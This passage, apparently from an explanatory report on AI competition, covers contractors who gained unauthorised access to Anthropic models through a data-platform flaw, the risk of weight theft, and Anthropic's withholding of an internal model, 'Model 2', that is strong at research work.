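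Withholding a teacher can also fail if outsiders gain access to the model or steal its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody is known to have trained a model on what the contractors saw. Anthropic also expects that closing legitimate routes to its models will make stealing their weights more attractive, and it says its security isn't designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

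Anthropic now combines the two approaches. It sells Fable with defences, but its August risk report disclosed "Model 2", a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it intended to keep for internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. It was much further ahead on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, scoring 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Keeping such a model private would deny rivals little general ability but could deny them substantial help with AI research. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept it back because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release or likely to speed up competitors. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it has used Model 2 to teach any model it sells.
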